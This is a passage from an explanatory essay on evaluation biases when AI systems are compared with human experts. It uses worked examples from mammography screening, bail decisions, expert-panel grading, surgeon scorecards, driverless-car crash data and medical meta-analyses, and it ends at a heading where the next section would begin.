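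| Radiologist's recalls, plus follow-up that finds 80% of the rest | 94 | 74% | 81% |

If only the women the radiologist recalls have biopsies, the radiologist appears to find every cancer and the AI appears to miss one in seven, although the AI's true detection rate is ten percentage points higher. The 20 women whose cancers only the AI spotted also count as its false alarms. The bias favours the radiologist here because the radiologist decided who would have a biopsy, and it would favour the AI if a clinic let the AI decide.

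Offering a biopsy to every woman either side flags doesn't reveal the 10 cancers that both missed, so both scores are too high. But they are too high by the same factor, so the ratio between them (70 to 80) is correct.

In most studies of stored mammograms, researchers can't order new biopsies, so they check which women were later diagnosed with cancer. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test a Google system that is now mainly of historical interest. British women are screened every three years, and the researchers counted any cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months, which includes the next round of screening. For American women, they allowed 27 months. The AI missed a smaller share of cancers than the radiologists who had originally read the scans, by 9.4 percentage points in the American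 data and 2.7 in the British.

Follow-up removes only part of the bias. In the invented example, it has to find more than half of the cancers the radiologist missed before the AI correctly comes out ahead. Some slow-growing cancers won't surface within three years, and some women move away. A cancer that turns up after three years may also have been invisible at the time of the scan, and it then counts as a miss for both the radiologist and the AI. Cancers the radiologist found are counted at once, but those flagged by the AI alone are counted only if they later come to light. If an AI still leads on cancers found, its true lead is therefore probably somewhat larger.

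The Swedish MASAI trial (*The Lancet*, 2026) compared screening with AI support against the usual reading by two radiologists. Over two years of follow-up, researchers counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, usually because a woman notices a symptom. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI support had found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. If all of those would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much, but they fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers were therefore slower-growing. Some would have surfaced later, and others might never have harmed anyone.

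### Defendants whom judges jailed

A missed cancer may be discovered later, but in other settings the decision prevents the outcome altogether. American judges decide after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and someone in jail can't skip a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which outcome data ("labels") exist only for cases where a human made a particular decision.

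*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those failed to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from age, the current charge and the criminal record.

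Scoring the algorithm on the released defendants shows how well it predicts their behaviour, but not whether it would decide better than a judge. If the algorithm would jail someone the judge released, the researchers know what that person did, but they don't know what someone the judge jailed would have done if the algorithm had released them.

Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records fails if judges notice things that nobody records, just as unmeasured severity undermines risk adjustment. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young defendants look identical on paper. The judge jails the 20 with tattoos, and 8 of the other 80, or 10%, miss court. The algorithm uses only the paper record, so it predicts that 10% of all 100 would miss court and recommends releasing them all. If 60% of the tattooed defendants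 would really have missed court, releasing everyone leads to 20 missed dates, twice the predicted 10.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues address this problem with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges releasing many more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants each to a lenient judge and a strict judge, more or less at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 100 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 76 miss court. The analysts start with the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. If 45 of them missed court, then 55 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 76 of the strict judge's 800. All the outcomes are known because the calculation includes only defendants who were released.

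In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The algorithm could have started from the lenient judges' decisions and jailed more defendants in order of predicted risk. It could then have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing the full 6.6 points more.

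The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. To support this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The comparison also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting unrecorded warning signs. If they were better, some of the algorithm's apparent advantage would come from their judgment, since the algorithm starts with the people they chose to release. The researchers tested this by training a model on defendants released by lenient judges and using it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. The predictions were close to what happened, so the lenient judges did not seem to be better at spotting such signs.

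Contraction can't show how an algorithm would do if it released people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues again estimated those people's outcomes from the outcomes of similar defendants. By this estimate, an algorithm making every decision would cut missed court dates by 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more missed dates. They then made an extreme assumption unfavorable to the algorithm, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court if released. About 58% of the first gain and 44% of the second remained, a reduction of roughly 14% in missed dates or 19% in jailings.

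Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. This is strong evidence that judges were ranking defendants badly. If they had private reasons for thinking these people were safe to release, those reasons were usually wrong.

### Criticism and refinements

Later researchers have mostly tried to replace parts of the method. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, something that affects who is released but doesn't otherwise affect how they behave. This lets researchers state formally when the data can determine the missing outcomes.

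Judges also have more options than jail or release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that they decide whether to set bail and how much. A defendant who will lose $5,000 by missing court has more reason to return than one released on a promise, so the first defendant's behaviour is a poor guide to what the second would do. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the decision as a choice between release and jail, and wrote that this made little difference to their results.

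Statistical corrections for missing data generally assume that every kind of case has some reasonable chance of a known outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is not credible when experts nearly always decide a type of case the same way. One proposed solution is to treat the experts' consistent verdict as correct and fill in the missing outcomes accordingly. That may be sensible for training an algorithm, but an evaluation that uses the filled-in outcomes can never find that the algorithm was right and the experts wrong on those cases.

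Another approach makes no assumption about the missing outcomes and calculates the range of possible results. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants. On those 700, an algorithm's decisions are right 600 times and the judges' 580 times. Nobody knows how the 300 jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The algorithm would also have jailed 290 of them, so it is right about exactly as many of those as the judges are. Only the other 10 can change the 20-case gap. The algorithm's overall lead is therefore between 10 and 30 cases, or 1 to 3 percentage points, although its accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

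Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the same principle to compare decision rules on accuracy and on fairness between two groups. When the known data show that an existing rule can't be among the best, they construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Such ranges become too wide to be useful when an algorithm and the experts disagree about many of the cases with no known outcome.

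Randomisation alone doesn't solve the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which judges received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, at some hearings but not others. Judges went against the score in slightly more than 30% of cases, and where they differed, the score tended to be harsher. The researchers still couldn't observe what defendants given cash bail would have done without it, and the trial had no group in which the score alone decided. They found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate and that, used alone, it did worse than the judges. This does not contradict the New York result, because the score is a simple points system and the New York algorithm was much more flexible. But it is a reason not to assume that a court would achieve the gains found in a simulation.

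The same idea could work in medicine wherever scans reach radiologists roughly at random and some radiologists recall many more women than others. Analysts would start with the women recalled by the radiologists with the highest recall rates, because those women have biopsy results.

### When experts supply the answer

Many tasks have no later outcome to check an answer against, so the reference standard is an opinion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a surgical risk calculator, which researchers could check against recorded deaths and complications, with a model that reads photographs of the retina, for which the right answer was the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists. A model outperforms doctors on such a test if it agrees with the panel more often than they do.

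When a panel of experts supplies the answer key, a doctor who shares the panel's errors can appear to beat a more accurate AI. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A doctor answers 850 correctly and an AI 880. The doctor trained in the same tradition as the panel and repeats its mistake on 60 of those 100 questions, while the AI repeats only 20. Scored against the panel's answers, the doctor gets 870 and the AI 820.

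| | Questions the panel got right (900) | Questions the panel got wrong (100) | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 810 right | 40 right, 60 with the panel | 85% | 87% |
| AI | 800 right | 80 right, 20 with the panel | 88% | 82% |

The AI loses by five points because it was right in cases where the panel was wrong. The bias can also favour the AI if its developers trained it on labels from the same kind of experts, since it will then have learned to make the same mistakes as the panel.

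Whether AI or human experts appear to perform better can also depend on how performance is measured. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated an AI that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first estimated the AI's results on 6,928 past patients. The outcomes of treatments that patients didn't get are unknown, so the researchers gave more weight to patients whose doctors chose what the AI would have chosen. By this estimate, the AI did significantly better than the doctors overall.

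Five sepsis experts then rated every possible treatment in six complex cases. Critical care physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, while always following the AI's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. The complexity of the cases explains part of the reversal, since the AI's estimated advantage had also vanished among past patients with the most complicated conditions, though the margins of error there were wide. The way treatments were judged may also explain some of it. A panel of specialists is likely to prefer what specialists usually do, while the estimate from past patients can be wrong if doctors chose treatments for reasons the records don't show.

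Experts also disagree with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems and three academic urologists judged which flags mattered. All three applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement the auditors used. An AI judge can disagree with the experts too. When one AI model replaced an expert panel in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons.

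Researchers often send a case to a referee only when the AI and the clinician disagree, so errors that both make go undetected. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that referees also review a random sample of the agreements, as the raters in the K Health study did, but without knowing the verdict. They also want researchers to keep the experts' original ratings, report results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they disagreed, and check whether a different but defensible set of answers would change the conclusion.

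## What gets counted and what gets published

Two sides can handle the same cases, with the true outcome known for every one, and still get different scores if evaluators count their failures by different rules. A 2015 dispute over American surgeons centered on how to count failures.

### Complications that came too early

On 14 July that year ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published Surgeon Scorecard, which gave "adjusted complication rates" for 16,827 named surgeons. It used Medicare billing records for 2009 to 2013 and covered eight planned operations, such as knee replacement, spinal fusion and gall bladder removal. ProPublica picked these because the patients are usually fairly healthy. It left out patients admitted through an emergency department, and gave no rate to a surgeon who had done an operation fewer than 20 times.

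An operation counted as having a complication if the patient died before leaving hospital, or if any hospital readmitted the patient within 30 days with a problem that a panel of doctors had linked to the operation. This definition covered 3,405 deaths and 63,173 readmissions, about 3% of some 2.3 million operations. An infection that staff treated before the patient went home did not count.

In *A Methodological Critique of the ProPublica Surgeon Scorecard*, published by the research institute RAND, Friedberg, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) advised patients not to treat the Scorecard's rates as a valid or reliable guide to any surgeon's results. They cited a study in which 67% of surgical complications occurred before discharge. ProPublica replied in *Our Rebuttal to RAND's Critique of Surgeon Scorecard* that the study mostly covered far more complicated operations, such as removal of the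 pancreas. In the study's one comparable category, breast surgery, 92% of complications occurred after discharge.

The critics then checked the operations that the Scorecard covers. *Response to ProPublica's Rebuttal of Our Critique of the Surgeon Scorecard*, by Friedberg, Bilimoria and colleagues, reports on more than 57,000 clinical registry cases of seven of the eight operations. Of the complications within 30 days, 88% occurred before discharge. *Evaluation of the ProPublica Surgeon Scorecard "Adjusted Complication Rate" Measure Specifications*, by Ban, Cohen and colleagues (2016), puts the figure at 84% for all eight. Two of the RAND critics worked on that study, so it isn't independent confirmation. But ProPublica's only evidence was the analogy with breast surgery, which most patients have without staying in hospital.

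The omission matters most when surgeons send patients home at different times. Suppose two surgeons each operate on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom get a serious infection. One surgeon discharges patients after two days, so 30 of the infections appear at home and lead to readmission. The other keeps patients for six days, and only five infections lead to readmission. The Scorecard's raw rates would be 3% and 0.5%, although both surgeons have an infection rate of 5%. Counting only deaths in hospital makes hospitals with short stays look better, while counting mainly readmissions makes them look worse.

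Ban and colleagues also found that hospitals' results on ProPublica's measure closely tracked their readmission rates (a correlation of 0.83) but only weakly tracked established measures of complications. The measure excluded 82% of the operations of these types in the registry, ranging from 42% of knee replacements to 96% of gall bladder removals.

ProPublica had a serious reason to count only deaths and readmissions, which are hard to dispute. Hospitals recorded complications during the first stay inconsistently, so including them would have favoured hospitals that kept poor records. I think ProPublica's critics were right about the label, though, because a patient who reads "complication rate" will not guess that most complications are missing. Friedberg and colleagues suggested renaming the measure or checking it against clinical records.

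The two sides also disagreed about how to adjust for hospitals. ProPublica's model held the hospital's effect constant so that surgeons would not be penalized for having a poor team. Friedberg and colleagues objected that some hospitals recruit better surgeons. Suppose every surgeon at one hospital has a true rate of 2% and every surgeon at another has 4%. The model can't separate the surgeons' effect from the hospitals', and if it attributes the difference to the hospitals, all the surgeons will appear equally good.

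### One set of crashes, five results

Self-driving taxis raise the same problem for an AI that is already in everyday use. They are compared with everyone who drives in the same cities, most of whom are not professionals and some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted. Taxi drivers would be a closer match, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says no public data cover taxi drivers' crashes and mileage well enough.

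Crash records for automated vehicles and human drivers also follow different reporting rules. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold ($1,000 in California and Texas). Many don't report even those, for instance to keep their insurance premiums down. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes.

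Three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tried to make the two records comparable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, such as those where a person was driving or the car had only scraped its underside. For the remaining 736, they ignored the cost of the car's sensors and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79.

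Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 372 of the 736. Of those 372, 25 were a yes and 39 were a maybe. These cars had covered about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues published the result in the fourth row of the table below. The other rows are calculated from their data, and the first row also uses a national rate that Waymo quotes.

| Waymo crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
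|---|---|---|---|
| All 372, against crashes nationwide | 7.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 times as high |
| All 372, against police records in the same cities | 7.4 | 4.06 | 1.8 times as high |
| About 83 with police involvement | 1.7 | 4.06 | 59% lower |
| 64 rated yes or maybe | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| 25 rated yes | 0.5 | 4.06 | 88% lower |

Besides the unequal reporting, the first row compares rates in different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own cars, so its records give the second kind of rate. The national figure of 1.9 counts crashes, and counting vehicles instead raises it to 3.3.

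The third row tests the researchers' judgement. Companies noted police involvement in 16% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues rated a no, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the yeses. The researchers concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the noes were by far the largest group, and if those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, not the 64 the researchers counted. Police who attend a crash don't always file a report, and they may take more interest in a car with no driver, so 83 is probably too high. Even with 83, Waymo's rate would be well under half the human one.

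Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar problem when a language model applied nearly the same test to reports up to August 2026. Companies had named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model rated 240 of those not worth reporting, nearly always because the written description didn't mention the police.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers instead adjust the human figures. Their latest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than human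 drivers would have had over the same distance. Reviewers have checked the method but not these newer totals.

Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the human injury crash rate by about 1.47. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, for which it has no estimate of underreporting, though people presumably report these more often.

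Waymo and the IIHS researchers, Teoh and colleagues, count injury crashes very differently but find almost the same advantage for Waymo's cars. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% lower. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49, which is 81% lower. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes, while Teoh and colleagues leave out, for example, people who complained of pain and then walked away. Waymo's method makes both rates about two and a half times as high, so the percentage difference barely changes. The periods differ, and some of the agreement may be luck, but the two results together are much more believable than either alone.

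The human crash rate also has to be adjusted for road type and location. Both teams excluded motorways from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study periods. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. This gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and got 1.27 for San Francisco. The correction for unreported injuries explains a small part of that fivefold difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of streets. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers by Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer by the one Teoh and colleagues used.

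Teoh and colleagues also pooled the cities in proportion to how much people drive in each, although Waymo's miles are distributed differently. This mismatch could have distorted the comparison a lot, but it made little difference. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles lowers the human rate for all police-reported crashes from 4.06 to about 3.84 and Waymo's lead from 68% to 67%.

Waymo's overall lead over human drivers was only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. The data fit this explanation. Human drivers had nearly the same rate of injury crashes in the two cities (1.27 and 1.33 per million miles), but about half as many police-reported crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, where the police probably record fewer minor ones.

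### What the adjustments leave out

Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers'. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this difference. Slower roads make serious injuries less likely whoever is driving, although they may have more junctions and pedestrians.

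Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were also empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's lead on injury crashes would fall from 81% to roughly 74%. Jang estimates that, across all the companies' driverless cars, occupancy explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Whether to correct for occupancy depends on the question, because putting fewer people at risk benefits the public but doesn't reflect driving skill.

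Towing is a worse measure of severity than it looks. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the imbalance, because the automated car is usually the one that another driver ran into, often while it was stopped. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself. When crashes with any tow are counted, backing crashes make up ten times as large a share of the automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed are counted, no backing crashes remain.

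Streetsblog argues in a headline that the average human is too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that a crash rate below the human rate doesn't make a deployment "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing with drivers at their best is also reasonable, but no one knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

The effect of better cars is easier to adjust for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The vehicle therefore accounts for little of Waymo's lead.

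The data are much less informative about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash, but at the human rate we would expect only about one in 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

### Driver assistance against the national average

For years, Tesla has published how many miles its customers drive per crash with its driver-assistance system switched on, alongside the US average. The two figures aren't comparable without adjustment, because drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and the average Tesla is newer than the average American car.

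Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and drive 30% of their miles on motorways. The national average is then 3.1. If an assistance system has no effect on safety but 90% of the miles driven with it are on motorways, cars using it would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, 58% fewer than average. If those cars are also newer and crash 20% less often for that reason, the figure falls to 1.04, about two-thirds below average.

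A driver has to supervise the automation and take over when it struggles, so the results reflect the performance of both. If the driver switches the automation off just before an impact, someone has to decide whether to attribute the crash to the driver or the automation. NHTSA's rules count any crash that happens within 30 seconds of the automation being on.

Crash counts without mileage can also make Tesla look more dangerous than it is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that Tesla accounts for most reported crashes with driver assistance, but that this reflects its fleet size more than its risk per mile.

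### Crashes without miles

Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate, so the 68% describes only Waymo. A company with poor results would have less reason to volunteer its mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers can't compare companies or technologies without mileage data.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, had 41 crashes in driverless operation that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly police-reportable, compared with Waymo's 64. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts can't be used to compare the companies' safety. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. General Motors closed Cruise in December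 2024. A claim that "self-driving cars" outperform human drivers leaves out Cruise if it is based only on Waymo, the company that published its mileage and survived.

Jang used rear-end crashes to learn about the other companies without their mileage. In any rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so for human drivers as a whole the two roles are equally common. The automated cars rear-ended another car only 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. If a car gets hit from behind roughly in proportion to how far it drives, the automated cars rear-end others about an eighth as often as people do. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was similar, at 14 per 100, but its upper limit was 45.

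The assumption could fail if automated cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, which would make the automated cars look safer than they are. This does not seem to be the case for Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' mileage data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers read. Jang's language model, using only the text, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang used the contact data instead. Teoh and colleagues relied on the text to determine which vehicle struck the other, so their estimate that Waymo caused 91% fewer rear-end collisions may be somewhat too high, although a company's framing may mislead careful human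 readers less than it misled the model.

### Reviews of AI against clinicians

In medicine, systematic reviews are meant to prevent anyone from choosing only the convenient studies by collecting every published comparison that meets fixed criteria. Their results have been less favourable to AI than those of individual studies, partly because so few of those studies were sound.

A 2019 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Xiaoxuan Liu, Livia Faes and colleagues covered 82 studies of deep learning, the technique behind most image-reading AI. Only 14 tested the software and health professionals on the same cases, using images from outside the software's training data. In those 14, the software detected 87.0% of diseased cases and the professionals 86.4%. The software correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy cases and the professionals 90.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

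A year later Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed the same kind of research in the *BMJ* and did not pool the results. They found two published randomised trials and 81 other studies. Of the 81, 58 had a high risk of bias, only nine had collected their data prospectively, and the typical study compared the AI with four experts. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts said the AI was at least as good as the clinicians.

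Mind Matters' *Is AI really better than physicians at diagnosis?* reported this review as showing that "nearly all" the studies fell short and that hopes for AI in imaging had been misplaced. This overstates the case against AI, because bias in a study that found AI better than physicians weakens the evidence for that finding without showing that AI is worse.

Both reviews are now dated, because the software they covered read one type of image for one or a few diseases. The 2025 meta-analysis in *npj Digital Medicine* by Hirotaka Takita and colleagues covers generative AI. It is the 83-study analysis that Emanuel and colleagues dismissed as out of date. The AI systems were right 52.1% of the time on average. Physicians as a group were 9.9 points more accurate, but the range of uncertainty ran from 2.3 points worse to 22 points better, so the difference could be chance. Non-specialists were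 about as accurate as the AI, while specialists were 15.8 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

Even for the models it covers, an average over 83 studies is hard to interpret, because the studies involved different diseases, levels of difficulty and doctors.

### Results that nobody published

A review can include only published results. Suppose 40 teams each test an AI on 100 cases and doctors on another 100, and both have a true accuracy of 70%. By luck, the AI will come out ahead in roughly half the tests, by about five points on average. If only those teams publish, a meta-analysis will pool about 2,000 cases per side and report that the AI leads by five points, give or take three. Although each team reported its results honestly, pooling them makes the false lead look more certain.

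Publication bias can also favor AI failures, since a journal or newspaper may find it interesting that a famous AI failed. Nobody knows how many comparisons researchers have abandoned, whether the AI won or lost. The risk of selective publication is probably greater for company studies than for hospital studies, because companies can test systems privately as often as they like, while a hospital has to collect patients first.

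Who does the study also seems to matter, judging by a dispute over medical AI in which the studies compared AI tools with each other and used physicians only as graders. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that researchers at the hospital group NYU Langone found that general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence, a tool that many American physicians use to look up medical evidence. The company behind OpenEvidence called for a retraction. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped develop and run the data collection and had paid the physicians who graded the answers.

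OpenEvidence says the first team also had an interest, because it had wanted the company's technology for a competing product. The team says it disclosed its interests properly. Since the two studies reached opposite results, it makes sense to want a third from researchers with no stake in the outcome.

### Conditions that drop out of the headline

People drop the conditions from even sound, published results when they repeat them. IIHS found that Waymo cars with no driver, on non-motorway roads in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024, were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than the average of all the people driving there. "Driverless cars are safer than people" omits the company, roads, places, dates, type of crash and the fact that the benchmark is an average. Teoh and colleagues warn in their abstract that the results apply only to the vehicles they studied.

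Omitting the years probably matters little if the cars have improved since, but omitting the company matters a great deal because the data contain no rate for any other company. In medical studies, the most important conditions to look for are who the doctors were, what they could look up and how the researchers chose the cases.

### Successes without attempts

Announcements of individual successes omit the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the success rate. If a company announces that its AI has solved 12 problems that experts could not, the AI may have attempted 15 problems, a success rate of 80%, or 5,000, a success rate of 0.24%. In either case, the 12 solutions show that the system can solve such problems, but not how likely it is to solve the next one.

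Repeated attempts help an AI much more when its answers are easy to check. An AI that succeeds in 3% of attempts at a problem has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If checking an answer is quick and reliable, as it is when a computer can verify a proof, this is nearly as good as solving it the first time, apart from the cost of the extra attempts. In diagnosis it is nearly useless, because a doctor given a hundred different diagnoses, one of them right, would still have to work out which one that was.

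Stories of a chatbot naming a disease that doctors had missed for years don't show how often chatbots fail in such cases. If a million people with an undiagnosed illness asked a chatbot and it was right for 2% of them, there would be 20,000 true stories of AI beating doctors, and the other 980,000 people would have little reason to tell theirs. The stories also leave out patients whose doctors found the answer at the first visit, since those patients never needed to ask a chatbot.

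## Study designs that make the comparison fair

Researchers can prevent many of these errors by deciding, before they collect results, which cases the AI and the experts will handle and how to count them. Randomising the cases removes the most bias, and adjusting the results statistically afterwards removes the least.

### Letting chance assign the cases

A randomised trial assigns each case to the AI or an expert by chance, so a case's difficulty can't influence who handles it. This holds for unrecorded factors, such as frailty, as well as for age and diagnosis. The two groups may still differ by luck, but these differences tend to shrink as the number of cases grows, and the confidence interval allows for them. This is why Deeks and colleagues could use two randomised trials to check risk adjustment.

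A 2023 *Nature* paper by Bryan He, Alan Kwan, David Ouyang and colleagues reports one of the few trials that randomised cases between an AI and a human professional. For each of 3,495 heart ultrasounds, either an AI or a sonographer (the technician who takes the scan) first estimated what share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A cardiologist then reviewed the estimate without knowing who had made it. The cardiologists changed the estimate by more than five percentage points for 16.8% of the AI's scans and 27.2% of the sonographers'. Asked to guess the source, they were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure the rest of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked.

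The trial still showed only that the AI beat sonographers, not cardiologists, and it used the cardiologists' judgement as the reference standard. The cardiologists had seen the AI's or sonographer's estimate before giving their own, so they probably let some errors stand that they would not have made themselves. This favours whichever side makes less noticeable errors.

Some trials randomise the doctors instead of the cases. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), which summarises a review led by researchers from Stanford and Harvard, cites a trial in which physicians who used AI alongside the usual resources made better treatment decisions than those without AI. Goh and colleagues randomised 92 physicians in that trial and gave them all the same five written cases. Randomisation made the two groups of physicians comparable, but the five cases were still not representative of medicine.

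### Judging the same consecutive cases

If a task has a right answer, researchers can do about as well by having both the AI and the expert judge every case. Pairing removes even chance differences in case mix, and it needs fewer cases. Suppose an AI and an expert judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 150, only the AI is right on 140, and only the expert is right on 110. The AI scores 74% and the expert 71%, a lead of 3 points with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. With separate sets of 1,000 cases, the margin would have been 3.9 points, and each would have needed about 1,600 cases to match the precision of the paired test.

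Researchers can't use pairing to compare the results of treatment, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Pairing also doesn't stop them from picking unusual cases. They can avoid that by taking consecutive cases, which means including every eligible patient who arrives during a set period.

ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023 by Karin Dembrower, Fredrik Strand and colleagues, compared AI with radiologists on the same 55,581 women who attended breast screening in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram, and radiologists discussed any scan that at least one of the three had flagged before deciding whether to call the woman back. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. The AI alone roughly matched two radiologists on ordinary screening scans. All three readers may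 have missed some cancers, which would make every total look more complete than it was. Radiologists also made the final decisions, so the study didn't test an AI working without them.

Graders of written answers should not know whether the AI or a human expert wrote each one. The graders in the K Health study did know. AI graders have other problems. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which changing only the AI grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. AI graders also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. For comparing two versions of a system, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend using cases and assessors that had no part in its development. Once developers revise the system in response to its score on those cases, the cases no longer provide an independent test.

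The experts should also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

A paired test with blinded graders still leaves the laboratory effect, the gap between how experts perform in a study and at work.

### Counting every eligible case

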